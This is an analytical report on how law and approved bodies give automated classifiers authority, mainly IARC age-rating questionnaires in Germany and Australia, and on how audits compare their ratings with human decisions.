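# Automated classifiers with regulatory authority: age ratings, copyright filters, benefit decisions and the certification of AI

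## What it means to give a classifier regulatory authority

A developer who wants to publish a mobile game in Germany submits it to an app store, which redirects the developer to a questionnaire about the game's content. Software in the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) system then looks up the answers in a matrix and generates an age rating. *Games and apps in the IARC system* (2019), by the German games rating body USK, describes these steps, and no person looks at the game during any of them. The rating is still legally valid. According to heise online's *Self-regulation*, the youth ministries of the German states have recognised the system's ratings, so a store that uses it meets its labelling duty under the Youth Protection Act.

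USK issues more than a million of these ratings a year. Its human examiners reviewed 1,876 games in 2023 and have reviewed about 51,000 since 1994, according to *Entertainment Software Self-Regulation Body*, a page by game, the German games industry association. At a million ratings a year, the software issues 51,000 in about nineteen days.

Copyright filters decide whether an uploaded video stays online, and tax and benefit agencies have used programs to determine who owes them money. The output counts as the decision, sometimes by statute and sometimes only because nobody checks it. AI developers and regulators face a similar arrangement when they use one AI model to grade another.

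### Classifiers and the roles they fill

A classifier is any procedure that puts a case into one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers can work in very different ways. The IARC matrix is a table of rules, so identical answers lead to identical ratings and anyone who has the table can trace why. Its weak point is that the developer may answer incorrectly. YouTube's copyright filter, Content ID, uses fingerprint matching, which reduces a recording to a compact signature and compares it with the signatures of works that rights holders have registered. It can detect that two recordings are the same, but not whether the uploader had a right to use the recording.

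A statistical risk score relies on correlations. ICO's *What is ADM*, draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes an insurer whose system reads drivers' social media posts, sorts them into "safe" and "unsafe" drivers, and sets their premiums accordingly. A language model can label almost any case from a description, but it leaves no table to consult afterwards, and rewording its instructions may change the label. A language model that labels another AI model's output is an AI judge.

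Legal terms do not always distinguish between kinds of classifier. An approved tool is software whose classifications a minister or authority has accepted as valid for legal purposes. Australia has such tools for films and games. Australian Classification's *Industry classifications* defines a classification tool as a questionnaire, computer program or other interface that lets "a person or artificial intelligence" classify content. A rule table and a language model would both fit that definition, though they fail in different ways.

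Most of the legal consequences depend on how the classifier's output is used. In triage, the classifier only chooses which cases a human will examine, as when a tax office's software picks 500 of 100,000 returns for inspection. In recommendation, it proposes an outcome that a person adopts or rejects. In decision, its output takes effect automatically.

In its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, defines automated decision making broadly enough to include data matching and preliminary summaries. But it insists on express legislative authority only for systems that make the administrative decision themselves. This is presumably because an official who receives a recommendation still exercises the power that Parliament gave to that official. When a system decides alone, no official has exercised the power unless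 a statute declares that the output counts as somebody's act. OPC therefore also wants the statute to nominate, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility. It warns that where a provision calls for judgment, such as whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person", a program that applies fixed criteria to everyone may defeat the provision's purpose.

In practice, the roles differ in who has to notice a mistake. If triage software wrongly selects a tax return, an inspector wastes time checking it; if it wrongly passes one over, probably nobody finds out. Someone reading a wrong recommendation may catch the error, but a wrong decision goes straight to the person it concerns, who must notice the error and then act on it.

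USK works in two of these roles at once. In its classic procedure, independent experts recommend a rating and representatives of the state issue it (USK, 2022). Under an agreement published in GV. NRW. (2024), the law gazette of North Rhine-Westphalia, the states then adopt the ratings as their own administrative acts unless one of them expressly decides otherwise for its territory. In the IARC procedure, the matrix determines the rating without an expert recommendation or a representative of the state.

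The boundaries between the roles are less firm than the definitions suggest. A hospital system that ranks patients by predicted risk sounds like triage, but the ICO treats it as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved, presumably because a lower place in the queue already affects the patient. A recommendation can also amount to a decision. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* counts a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement", so having a clerk approve every proposal unread may not be enough to make the system's output a recommendation. Much now depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the Act, whose relevant rules took effect on 5 February 2026, as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive scheme built on safeguards.

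### Approved bodies and regulated self-regulation

An approved self-regulation body is an organisation founded by an industry and recognised by a public authority as competent to apply a legal standard. One example is USK, whose sole stakeholder is the games industry association. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the state supervisor, the KJM, recognised USK's online arm in September 2011. The KJM is a commission of experts that acts for the media authorities of the German states.

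The *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* (2002), the German federal states' treaty on protecting minors in broadcasting and online media, sets the conditions for approval. The body's examiners must be independent and expert. Many companies must fund the body, so that it does not depend on one of them. It needs guidelines for its decisions, rules of procedure that allow for review, and a complaints office. It must hear the company concerned before it decides and give written reasons afterwards. Wagner (2017), in *„Regulierte Selbstregulierung“ als Steuerungsmodell im Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag*, points out that a body that meets these conditions has a right to approval, so the KJM has no discretion to refuse it.

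Companies join because membership protects them. If the KJM believes that a member's online game breaches the youth protection rules, it must take the matter to the approved body first. It may act against the company only if the body's decision, or its failure to decide, exceeded the legal limits of its margin of judgment. This protection does not cover the gravest content, such as incitement to hatred. Under this system of regulated self-regulation, approved industry bodies make the first decisions, and a public supervisor may step in only within set limits. The KJM can object to a decision that exceeds the margin and demand its annulment, and it can withdraw approval from a body whose practice departs from the treaty. It cannot overturn a defensible rating because it would have chosen another. On Wagner's reading, the bodies are nonetheless still private actors, and the state has transferred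 no sovereign powers to them.

Dreyer and Schulz (2023), in *Entwurf zur Reform des Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrages (6. MÄStV)*, list the circumstances that give a state reason to accept this arrangement: a large number of providers, content that keeps changing, companies that know more than their supervisor, and legal limits on state control of content. They also call such systems unstable, because a body can no longer do its work if companies have little reason to join it. Their institute helped to introduce the concept into German media policy, so they are not neutral about its merits, but the list is sound regardless of who wrote it. The first two circumstances also push an approved body towards using software.

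That last step is in tension with the approval conditions, which describe human examiners whose independence and expertise can be checked. A matrix has neither quality, and how good it is depends on the care taken in writing it. The German federal states seem to have recognised this difference, because their treaty withholds one legal effect from automated ratings. If a game has not been cleared for an age group under the Youth Protection Act, the law presumes that it is harmful to that group. An earlier rating by an approved body can displace the presumption, but not if the rating rested conclusively on an automated system.

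### Where the authority comes from

Age ratings have the most explicit source of authority. The Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Jugendschutzgesetzes* (2021) lets film and game platforms rely on an automated rating system if the highest state youth authorities have recognised it, an approved body runs it, and no rating from a human procedure exists. The Australian Parliament's *Classification (Publications, Films and Computer Games) Amendment (Classification Tools and Other Measures)* (2014) achieves a similar result through a legal fiction. Once the minister approves a tool, the law treats its decisions as decisions of the Classification Board, the public body that rates films and games. The Board may revoke a tool's decision and substitute its own whenever it would have chosen a different rating or different consumer advice, which is a much lower threshold than the German margin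 of judgment.

Copyright filters have no such approval. A platform that hosts other people's uploads risks liability for infringing ones, so it builds or buys a filter to reduce that risk. Liability law leaves the filter's design largely to the platform. The filter's power over uploaders comes from the platform's control of its servers and from the terms of use they accepted. A match has no official status as a finding of infringement, and a court could reach the opposite result about the same video, but for most uploaders the match is final in practice.

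State agencies are at the other extreme, because an agency has only the powers that law gives it. Australia has granted these powers one statute at a time. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and some with none. The Royal Commission on Robodebt, an automated debt recovery scheme that it found unlawful, strongly criticised this piecemeal approach. Australia still had no general statute in September 2026, when Kate Chaney MP proposed one in a private member's bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*.

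These differences matter most when something goes wrong. An agency that acts without statutory authority acts unlawfully, even if its arithmetic is right. A rating from an unrecognised tool does not satisfy the labelling duty. A platform's copyright match has no official status, so an uploader who disputes a mistaken one has to argue about the content itself, usually with the platform or the rights holder. A certification of an AI system is a formal statement, by a body with standing, that the system meets a stated standard. An AI judge has no standing of its own, so whoever relies on its verdict must get that standing from an approval, a statute or a contract.

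### Accuracy, appeal, drift and accountability

A classifier's accuracy depends on the reference decision, which is the human or official judgment that its output is scored against. For an automated game rating, this could be the rating that a panel of examiners gives the same game. The panel can be wrong, and two panels may disagree, so the score measures how often the classifier agrees with an authority and only indirectly measures how often it is right.

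Suppose a panel examines 1,000 games and finds that 50 belong in the category "16 and over" or higher. An automated tool puts 45 of those 50 there, so its sensitivity, the share of true violations that it flags, is 90%. It correctly leaves 931 of the other 950 games below that line, so its specificity, the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, is 98%. Even with these high rates, 19 of the 64 games it flags, about three in ten, are harmless. At a million games a year with the same mix, it would miss 5,000 games and wrongly restrict 19,000. A tool that never flagged anything would still agree with the panel on 95% of the games, so a single accuracy figure is not very informative.

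How the auditor picks the cases matters just as much. A random audit checks cases drawn by chance. If 25 of 500 such ratings are wrong, the error rate for the whole register is probably between 3% and 7%. A targeted audit checks cases that looked risky or drew complaints. If 200 of 500 of those ratings are wrong, the auditor has found 200 errors worth correcting but has learned almost nothing about the rest of the register. Experiments can also measure accuracy, but their conditions may be tidier than real use.

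An appeal process can be judged by whether a person can get a wrong output changed, and how much time and money that takes. Statutes set the formal terms. Under the Australian Act as passed in 2014, an application to revoke a tool's rating had to reach the Board within three months unless the minister allowed longer, and the minister could restrict who may apply. Dispute records show how people use such rights, but they are unreliable evidence of accuracy. Few disputes may mean that there are few errors, or that nobody knows about the appeal route. Complaints are also skewed, because developers have reason to contest a rating that is too strict but not one that is too lenient.

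Drift is the loss of fit between a classifier and its task after approval, because the rules, the cases or the tool changed. The German reform of 2021, for example, changed the rules by requiring raters to consider risks from chat functions, in-game purchases and gambling-like mechanisms. A questionnaire that covered only violence, sex and language would have been out of date the day the reform took effect, even if its code had not changed. Records kept over time can reveal this in a way that an audit from the year of approval cannot, particularly if someone rates the same cases again under the current rules.

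Accountability concerns who must explain an error, correct it and pay for it. Error rates don't measure this, since a very accurate system may have nobody who answers for its remaining mistakes. The evidence comes from statutes, which name the person or body that should answer, from inquiries, which reconstruct who knew what and when, and from court rulings, which settle who in fact bears the consequences.

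## How law and approved bodies hand age ratings to automated tools

IARC is a coalition of rating bodies that share one questionnaire but keep their own standards. IARC dates its launch to 2013, with four members: ClassInd in Brazil, the ESRB in North America, PEGI in Europe and USK in Germany. Authorities from Australia, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia have joined since. Some of the nine are government bodies and others, like USK, are industry bodies. According to IARC's *FAQs*, app stores pay to license the software and build it into their game submission process, and developers use it for free.

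### From questionnaire to label

Developers can reach the questionnaire only through a licensed store. The questions cover violence, swearing, sexual content, nudity, gambling and similar material, as well as functions such as chat, location sharing and in-game purchases. If the game contains little of this, the developer finishes in a few minutes and receives the ratings immediately.

Each authority has programmed its own rules for turning the answers into a rating. If a developer reports a casino mini-game played with virtual chips, one authority's rules may put any simulated gambling in its highest age category, while another's may put it in a category for teenagers. The developer answers once and gets both ratings. The age scales also differ. USK's steps are 0, 6, 12, 16 and 18, and PEGI's are 3, 7, 12, 16 and 18. The nine authorities therefore have to agree only on what to ask, not on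 what is suitable for a ten-year-old. However, a feature missing from the questionnaire cannot affect any of the nine ratings.

Each region's output consists of an age rating, content descriptors and a list of interactive elements. A store shows its users the version for their own region, so a German parent might see a USK rating of 12 with the reasons "fantasy violence" and "pressure to act". IARC keeps no public register of its own, though some authorities have a legal duty to publish their local ratings. The developer also receives a certificate number, which other participating stores can use to retrieve the same ratings, so the developer doesn't have to fill in the form again. However, one wrong answer can produce a wrong label in several countries and in every store that accepts the certificate.

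IARC acknowledges that there are too many products for the authorities to review each one before it goes on sale, so some ratings will need changing later. This is also why the system mostly serves digital stores, and why only licensed stores may normally display its ratings. An authority can send a new rating to a licensed store through a software interface, but it cannot reprint a box already on a shelf. Until the correction arrives, children can download the game under the wrong label.

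The authorities can correct a rating after their own monitoring or at the developer's request. USK also reviews ratings in response to outside complaints. On Xbox, for example, a developer who disagrees with a rating can request a check through a link that appears when the system generates the rating, according to Xbox's documentation. The developer must briefly explain why the rating should be different, and the authority may ask for video clips or a playable copy of the game. Each authority then decides for its own territory.

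### Germany's three routes to a valid label

USK has issued IARC ratings for more than ten years under the German states' media treaty. The federal Youth Protection Act is a separate law with its own labels, and the Bundestag extended its labelling duty to online platforms only in 2021. Under § 14a(1) of the Act, a film or game platform may offer a title only with a clearly visible age label. That label can come from the joint procedure of the states and a self-regulation body. For games, this is USK's panel procedure. According to Elternguide.online, the states' permanent representative can either adopt the experts' recommendation or appeal against it. An approved body can also issue the label by itself, as can a company's youth protection officer certified by such a body. No. 3 of the provision admits a rating from a recognised automated system only if none of these labels exists.

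The order matters because the routes can produce different ratings. If a panel has rated a game 16 and the matrix would generate 12, the platform has to display 16. The duty does not apply to platforms that can show they have fewer than a million users in Germany, or to titles that only adults can access.

An automated rating must meet the same substantive standard as a panel's. The Act requires raters to make a concrete forecast of the danger from features such as chat or purchases, and to consider any safeguards. USK's *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Konsultation zur Folgenabschätzung des Gesetzes über digitale Fairness* (2025), a submission to a European Commission consultation, describes how its panels do this. They estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm, consider whether spending limits, parental controls or moderation reduce it, and raise the age only if a considerable risk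 remains. According to game, just under 30% of the games that USK evaluated in 2024 posed risks of this kind, but only about a third of those received a higher rating, because the others had sufficient parental controls.

A matrix can take a developer's answers about safeguards into account, but not whether those safeguards work. The weight of each answer is fixed in advance, so every game with the same answers gets the same rating. That may be good enough for a puzzle game with a small in-game shop, but it is less convincing for a large online game whose risks depend on how well its moderators do their job.

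When the state youth authorities recognised IARC in early 2025, the ratings that stores already displayed began to satisfy the federal duty, and almost nothing else changed for the stores. The recognition covers Google Play, the Nintendo, PlayStation and Microsoft stores, the Epic Games Store, Fortnite and several others. GamesMarket's *USK Annual Statistics* (2026) notes that Apple and Steam, the PC games store, use their own rating systems and remain outside IARC.

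Little is public about the examination that IARC passed. Heise online reported that it took years. Josefine Paul, the youth minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, whose state leads on the subject, called the system "a modern, internationally compatible solution", and USK's managing director, Elisabeth Secker, spoke of an important milestone, according to GamesMarket. Neither outlet's report contains a test standard, a sample of games or an error rate. The ministries may well have had good data. Their representatives take part in USK's panel procedure, so they were in a good position to compare IARC's ratings with the panels' ratings.

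USK's submission nevertheless presents the recognition as proof of the model's legitimacy and effectiveness. The recognition is good evidence of legitimacy, in the sense that the competent authorities accepted the system under a procedure that parliament had laid down, but judging effectiveness would require seeing what the authorities found.

The provision covers films as well as games. The FSK, the film industry's counterpart to USK, is wholly owned by the industry's umbrella association. It is recognised under both the federal Act and the states' treaty, as its *Stellungnahme zur Reform des Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrages* (2023) sets out. The FSK also has a classification tool. If a state representative adopts the tool's result, the label comes from the joint procedure and a person has exercised the authority. To have legal effect without any human decision, the result would need the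 kind of recognition that IARC received.

### From last resort to requirement

Since 1 December 2025, a newer version of the German federal states' media treaty has required a youth protection setting in operating systems that children commonly use. Once a parent switches the setting on and enters an age, the device installs apps only from stores that have an automated rating system, and it opens only apps whose label fits the age, unless the parent unlocks others one by one. The operating system's own app store must label apps through an automated system that an approved self-regulation body provides and the KJM, the states' media supervisor, has recognised. Automated rating is therefore compulsory in these app stores, whereas under § 14a it is the last resort.

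The duty binds a company only after the KJM has named its operating system and a transition period has passed. The treaty gave the KJM one year to name the systems and recognise rating tools for the first time, with reviews at least every three years after that. This recognition is separate from the one the youth ministries granted in 2025, so the same tool may have to satisfy two authorities under two laws.

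The KJM must also set the requirements for automated rating systems in agreement with the approved self-regulation bodies, which provide the tools it will then assess. Involving them makes practical sense, since USK probably knows more about rating games by questionnaire than anyone at the KJM does, but it also gives the tools' owners some influence over how strict the assessment will be. The KJM has only limited power to overrule a body's decision, and that limit has already been litigated in a dispute over a filter program called JusProg.

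The German federal states' official reasons for the treaty, the *Begründung zum Sechsten Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2025), explain that these systems determine an age level from the provider's own statements, and that the KJM must recognise them to secure a uniform standard. A developer describes an app, a matrix converts the description into an age, and the phone's operating system blocks or opens the app by comparing two numbers, without assessing the content. Recognition by the KJM can ensure that the conversion is sound, but not that the developer's description is true.

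The KJM has meanwhile accepted full automation for a different task, checking users' ages. *KJM approves AI-supported auto-identification age verification system* (Meese, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the KJM approved cidaas ID validator, which websites can use to restrict pornography and similar content to adults. The software checks an identity document, scans the user's face on video, tests whether a live person is present and compares the face with the document. No employee takes part, although the KJM's criteria generally require personal contact, at least by live video, the first time a provider identifies a user.

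This approval is easier to defend than an automated age rating because the identity check concerns a fact, the user's age, and relies on a document that the user did not write. Whether a game is suitable for twelve-year-olds is a judgment, and the IARC procedure bases it only on the developer's own description of the game.

### Ministerial approval in Australia

Australia approves tools one at a time. The minister has approved four: the IARC tool for mobile and online games, and tools from Netflix, Amazon and Spherex for films and series. Australian Classification's *Develop and use a classification tool* lists what the minister must consider. A tool must produce ratings and consumer advice consistent with the Classification Board's decisions, be able to refuse classification, respond to changes in the national scheme and report its decisions to the National Classification Database. The minister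 can attach conditions to an approval and revoke it if the tool doesn't meet them.

Consistency with the Board is a more definite standard than anything public about the German examination, because it specifies whose decisions a tool's are compared with. It is less clear how consistent a tool has to be. The department assesses a tool's accuracy before approval and also helps the developer program its logic. This help probably makes the tools better, but it means that the department is assessing a product it helped to write.

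It is hard to tell how much each tool uses AI, because Australian Classification describes all four in the same terms, as algorithms and logic rules that reflect the national criteria. IARC's rule table does not need AI. The official description of the Netflix, Amazon and Spherex tools would fit a system in which employees tag scenes by hand, one in which a model analyses the video, or a mixture of both. The national database labels every tool decision "External API", which shows that a tool rated the film but not whether a person watched it.

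An IARC rating takes effect when it appears in the database, which happens automatically once the game is live in a store. Australian Classification's *Use the IARC Global Rating Tool* explains that the rating then applies to identical versions in other formats, including boxed copies. German law is stricter and requires boxed games to be rated through the panel procedure. An Australian publisher who wants confirmation for a boxed release can apply for a certificate. The Board assesses the tool's rating before issuing one, and may ask for gameplay footage. These applications lead the Board to check some of the tool's decisions, but games with a boxed release are not typical of what the tool rates.

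Under section 22CH of the Classification Act, the Board can revoke a tool's decision, but this depends on somebody noticing a problem. The Board may check a decision if the minister, the tool's owner or the publisher asks, or if the rating looks too high or too low. Anyone may complain, and the department must reply in writing. After revoking a decision, the Board classifies the title itself, publishes the new rating and notifies the tool's owner.

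Australian law treats people who do the same work differently from automated tools. The Parliament of Australia's *Classification (Publications, Films and Computer Games) Amendment (Industry Self-Classification and Other Measures)* (2023) allows trained and accredited individuals to rate films and games for industry. Before revoking one of their decisions, the Board must explain its grounds and allow seven days for a reply. After two revocations within twelve months, the head of the department may order retraining, and the person cannot rate anything until it is complete. After three, the person can lose their accreditation.

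No tool could satisfy these rules. The IARC tool made 394,619 decisions in Australia in 2024–25, so three revocations in a year would be about one decision in 130,000. Counting errors works for a person who rates perhaps a few hundred titles, but the sensible measure for a tool is its error rate, which the Board can learn only by checking a sample of its decisions.

Australian law also requires the tools to be able to refuse classification, a decision it does not let accredited people make. An accredited person may not classify anything that would probably be refused classification or fall into the category for explicit sex. Presumably the rules differ because a person who comes across such material can stop and send it to the Board, while software that issues ratings instantly has to return some result. Without the option to refuse, it would have to give the worst content an ordinary rating.

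### Human decisions with AI assistance in Britain

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), the UK's independent film and video regulator, uses AI to flag content but leaves the rating to its staff. Before the streaming service HBO Max launched in Britain in March 2026, the BBFC had to classify the service's entire catalogue. The BBFC's AI tool, Mira, flagged violence, nudity, strong language and other issues, and identified how strong each one was and when it occurred. Compliance officers then reviewed this data and set every age rating and content warning, according to the BBFC (2026).

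The BBFC completed the work in six months and estimates that it would otherwise have taken about 1,570 officer working days. These figures are not directly comparable, because six months contain about 130 working days and about twelve officers could have done the work in that time without AI. The saving may still be large, but calculating it would require the number of days officers actually spent.

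The officers' final say protects against false alarms better than against missed scenes. An officer can check a harmless scene that the tool has flagged and move on. But the officer will notice a violent scene the tool missed only by watching that part of the film anyway, and the time saved presumably comes from not watching everything. Mira does triage within each film and the officer makes the decision, so the rating is only as reliable as the tool's sensitivity, even though a person signs it. The BBFC argues that Mira reduces human error by spotting details that the eye could miss, which is plausible when an officer is tired after hours of viewing, but its announcement gives no figure for what Mira misses.

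That announcement was about a government grant of £988,856 to turn Mira from a proof of concept into a commercial software service by the end of September 2026. The BBFC wants the tool to cut the creative industry's costs. A regulator that sells such a tool has a financial interest in the tool's reputation, so it would face an awkward choice if its own examiners began to find serious faults.

In its other arrangements with streaming services, the BBFC has moved further away from rating individual titles itself. Netflix has rated its own British catalogue under BBFC guidelines for more than five years. Amazon's Prime Video switched to the same model in July 2025 after a twelve-month pilot. The BBFC trains Prime Video's staff and audits its ratings. HBO Max is due to follow, so officers' control over every title in its catalogue may be temporary.

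Netflix and Amazon rate their own content in both Britain and Australia, but under different legal arrangements. In Australia, statute treats their tools' decisions as those of a public board. The British partnerships are voluntary, and the BBFC's influence comes from its audits and the value of its name. The BBFC reports that 96% of parents find the Netflix ratings helpful. This shows that parents use and like the ratings, but they usually have no second rating to compare them with.

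### The case for delegation, and who supplies the facts

The first argument for automated ratings is volume. In 2025, the IARC system issued 1.3 million German ratings, while USK's panels reviewed 1,675 games. In Australia in 2024–25, the tool made 394,619 decisions, compared with 821 by the Classification Board. Patricia Vance, president of the ESRB and chairperson of IARC, recalled that when Google began assigning IARC ratings in 2015, the system rated more games on the first day than the ESRB had in its history.

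At their 2025 pace, USK's panels would need about 776 years to review one year of IARC ratings. So the realistic alternative to an automated rating is usually a store's own label or no label at all. The holders of this authority also defend it on quality and cost. Paul emphasised that parents get uniform and transparent guidance. In its submission, USK claims that regulated self-regulation saves the state considerable effort and money, brings in expertise, and stays under control because public authorities take part at several levels.

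The argument from volume is strong, but many IARC ratings are for products much smaller than the games that reach a panel. Fortnite lets users build and publish their own small games, called islands, and Epic Games' *Creative Islands* requires the creator of every new island to complete the questionnaire. The system also rates apps that aren't games. Nobody would convene a panel for most of these islands and apps. Nor does volume rule out every form of human involvement. If an examiner spent ten minutes on each of the 1.3 million products, the work would occupy roughly 135 people full time for a year. That would be expensive for an industry body, but far more feasible than sending every product to the panels, which would take 776 years at their 2025 pace. A random sample of 1,675 ratings, as many cases as the panels handled in 2025, would be enough to estimate an error rate of about 5% to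 within roughly one percentage point.

USK also defends its ratings by citing a procedure that most of them never went through. Secker has said that their credibility comes from diverse review panels whose members "weigh up each case individually". That is a fair account of the 1,675 reviews, but the 1.3 million automated ratings get their credibility from the panels only indirectly, through the matrix that USK wrote to reflect the panels' practice. This may be enough if the matrix is good and the answers entered into it are true.

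The main objection here is that the party that wants the rating supplies the facts on which it is based. A developer gains from a low age rating because more people can then buy the game. Most developers are probably honest, but even an honest one may misjudge where "comic violence" ends, forget a scene that a colleague added, or rush through the form to get the game released. In the panel procedure, experts examine the game and can correct the company's view, whereas the IARC software has only the developer's answers to work from.

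Questionnaires are probably adequate when developers have nothing to hide. Developers know their game better than anyone, including every scene of a hundred-hour game that a panel may see only in part. A store also has some leverage, since developers cannot sell a game there without completing the questionnaire. Corrections are quick once an authority has decided on one. These advantages help less with the games that matter most for youth protection, because their developers have the most to gain from understating the content.

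Developers have no reason to contest a rating that is too low, so their requests will not fill this gap. Nobody with the power to change such a rating will see the game unless an authority happens to check it or a parent complains. Authorities can find out how common such ratings are only by comparing automated ratings with the games.

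## Audits that compare automated age ratings with human decisions

Australia compared the IARC tool's ratings with human decisions before it approved the tool for permanent use. The tool rated games in a pilot from July 2015 to June 2016, while an officer of the federal department responsible for classification played a random sample and checked their ratings. The results are in the Department of Communications and the Arts' *Evaluation of the IARC pilot* (2016), which the department marked "For Official Use Only" and later released under freedom of information law.

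Before the pilot, almost no mobile game had an Australian rating. The Classification Board rated 514 computer games in 2014–15, and developers submitted few, if any, of the hundreds of thousands of games then available online. The tool issued 496,311 ratings in its pilot year. Google Play used it from the start, and Microsoft and Nintendo joined later in the year.

### How the pilot checked the ratings

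The officer downloaded each game, played it, and recommended a rating and consumer advice to the Board's Director. Consumer advice is the short line next to a rating, such as "Mild violence, online interactivity". The Director accepted the recommendation or made a different decision. If the result differed from the tool's, the officer compared the developer's answers with the game's content to see whether the developer had answered wrongly or the tool had turned correct answers into the wrong rating.

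The Director, rather than a full panel, therefore usually made the reference decision, based on one officer's experience of the game. The officer seems to have already known the tool's rating, which may have made agreement more likely in borderline cases. The same branch of the department had helped design the tool, so it had some interest in a good result, although it openly described the tool's faults in its evaluation.

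The department aimed for 420 random audits and completed 432. It drew roughly equal numbers, about 86 games each, from five ratings: G (general), PG (parental guidance), M (mature), MA 15+ (under-15s need an accompanying adult) and R 18+ (adults only). Equal numbers were sensible because some ratings are far more common than others. According to the Classification Board, 75% of the tool's ratings in 2021–22 were G and 0.3% were R 18+. A random sample of 432 from that year would have contained one or two R 18+ games, too few to learn much about that rating.

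The raw results no longer represent the whole register, so the department weighted the result for each rating by that rating's share of all the tool's decisions. The following invented numbers show how this works.

| Tool's rating (illustrative) | Share of all ratings | Games audited | Board agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75% | 100 | 90 |
| Middle | 20% | 100 | 70 |
| High | 5% | 100 | 40 |

The Board agreed with 200 of these 300 ratings, or 67%. But three quarters of the ratings in the register are low, and the tool does well on those. Weighting each level's agreement rate by its share of the register gives 0.75 × 90% + 0.20 × 70% + 0.05 × 40% = 83.5%, which is the right estimate of how often the Board would agree with a rating drawn at random from the register. This figure depends very little on the high ratings, and would drop by only one percentage point if agreement on them fell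 from 40% to 20%.

### What 81% agreement means

In the pilot, the weighted agreement rate was about 81%. If G ratings made up three quarters of the register at the time, as they did in 2021–22, this estimate depends mainly on the roughly 86 G games in the sample and has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The department called this a generally high accuracy rate and concluded that the tool was meeting its main objective of protecting children and the wider community from inappropriate content, but said accuracy needed more work, particularly in the higher categories. The minister then approved the tool for ongoing use, according to Australian Classification's *IARC classification tool approved*. Agreement in about four cases out of five was evidently consistent enough for approval.

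For a parent, a label that matches the Board's view four times out of five is much better than no label. That level of agreement is harder to accept if the law treats every label as the Board's own decision. On the pilot's estimate, about 94,000 of the 496,311 ratings differed from what the Board would have given.

The agreement rate also counts all mismatches equally. A G rating that should have been PG will rarely do much harm, but the tool effectively banned a detective game called *Sherlock Criminal Case 1* by refusing it classification, and the Board then rated it PG. Mistakes matter most at the boundary between M and MA 15+, because the ratings up to M are only advisory and the two above it restrict who may have the game. It would be more useful to report how often the tool put a game on the wrong side of that boundary, and in which direction.

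### Why the tool and the Board disagreed

In the pilot, developers mostly overstated what was in their games. The developer of *Whack a Mole* declared blood and gore that the officer couldn't find. The developer of *Train War Sniper 3D* declared a high level of blood and gore, so the tool rated the game R 18+. The Board found only moderate violence and lowered the rating to M. The tool also rated the strategy game *Clash of Clans* M, which the Board lowered to PG.

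The officer tried to ask developers why they did this but never got a clear explanation. The department thought that caution, language barriers and different cultural standards might all contribute. The questionnaire was also part of the cause, since developers tended to tick "blood and gore" when a game showed only a few spots of blood. That kind of error is easy to fix with a better explanation next to the question.

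Some of this apparent over-declaration may have been accurate. The department counted content as non-existent if officers didn't find it during the audit, and an officer who plays a long game for a short time will miss content in the later levels that the developer knows about. A short play session therefore makes honest declarations look exaggerated, and it also makes concealed content hard to find.

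The audits found only three games in which the developer had failed to declare content that would have raised the rating. The department had identified such omissions beforehand as a key risk, and it called the low number "an excellent outcome". Three in 432 is less than 1%, but that percentage can't be applied to the whole register because games were sampled equally across ratings. Assuming that all three came from the random sample and that the ratings were distributed as in 2021–22, they would represent about 13,000 games in the register if the tool had rated them all G, but about 400 if it had rated them all MA 15+.

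The evidence still counts against routine cheating by developers. If many of them had hidden obvious violence or gambling to get a lower rating, an officer who played 432 games would have found more than three cases. The evidence is weaker against rare, deliberate concealment. If one G game in 200 belonged in MA 15+, a random sample of 86 G games would contain none of them about 65% of the time.

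Many free games show advertisements for other games, and these change from one session to the next. The tool rates the game without its advertisements, but the Board has to treat any advertisement that appears during testing as part of the game. If a harmless puzzle game showed an advertisement for a casino game, the Board rated the puzzle game M. Advertisements like this explained most of the cases in which the Board raised a G rating. Neither the developer nor the tool had made a mistake in the ordinary sense, and the Board might have confirmed the G in another session.

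The remaining errors came from the tool's own rules. Some combinations of answers produced ratings that nobody had intended, and the rules could not reproduce the Board's judgments in borderline cases. Australia could not fix these errors alone, because all IARC members share the tool and its owners revise it in batches. The department expected the next revision in late 2016.

### Eighteen objections

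Developers asked for a rating check 13 times during the pilot, and members of the public made five complaints. The department took these low numbers as signs that, in general, developers agreed with their ratings and consumers were satisfied.

Its own audits make this hard to believe. If about 94,000 ratings were wrong by the Board's standard, there was one request or complaint for roughly every 5,200 wrong ratings. Most of the wrong ratings were too strict, and developers could ask for a free check, but hardly any did. When the officer wrote to developers whose ratings the Board had changed, few replied. Many probably cared little about the Australian rating of a free mobile game.

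Consumers had another reason to stay silent, since only 19% of respondents to a national survey for the evaluation had heard of the tool. About half thought Australian ratings in app stores were a good thing, and nearly all the others were neutral.

Complaints were also difficult to investigate. Of the five games that people complained about, only two were still available for download when the officer came to audit them. In January 2016, the press reported that players of *Survival Island: Australia Story*, which the tool had rated MA 15+, could kill Indigenous Australians. Google removed the game so quickly that the department could not get a copy. It audited 29 other games by the same developer instead and found 24 rated correctly, five rated too strictly and none too leniently. That is mildly reassuring about the developer, but nobody established whether *Survival Island* itself was rated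 correctly.

### The checks of 2024–25

Since the pilot, the Board and trained departmental staff have continued to check ratings. The Board publishes the results in its annual reports, and Australian Classification's *Annual reports* lists editions up to 2025–26. In 2024–25, staff and Board members checked 4,621 IARC ratings and revoked 3,841 (83%), according to the Classification Board (2025).

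The 83% figure includes 1,649 revocations (43%) in which only the consumer advice changed. The Board changed the rating itself in 2,192 of the 4,621 checks (47%), raising it in 1,892 and lowering it in 300. The table gives the same calculation for the three film and television tools and for accredited classifiers, the trained people who rate titles for industry.

| Classifier | Decisions, 2024–25 | Checked | Rating changed | Only advice changed | Share of checks with a changed rating |
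|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | 394,619 | 4,621 | 2,192 | 1,649 | 47% |
| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 | 10 | 22 | 22% |
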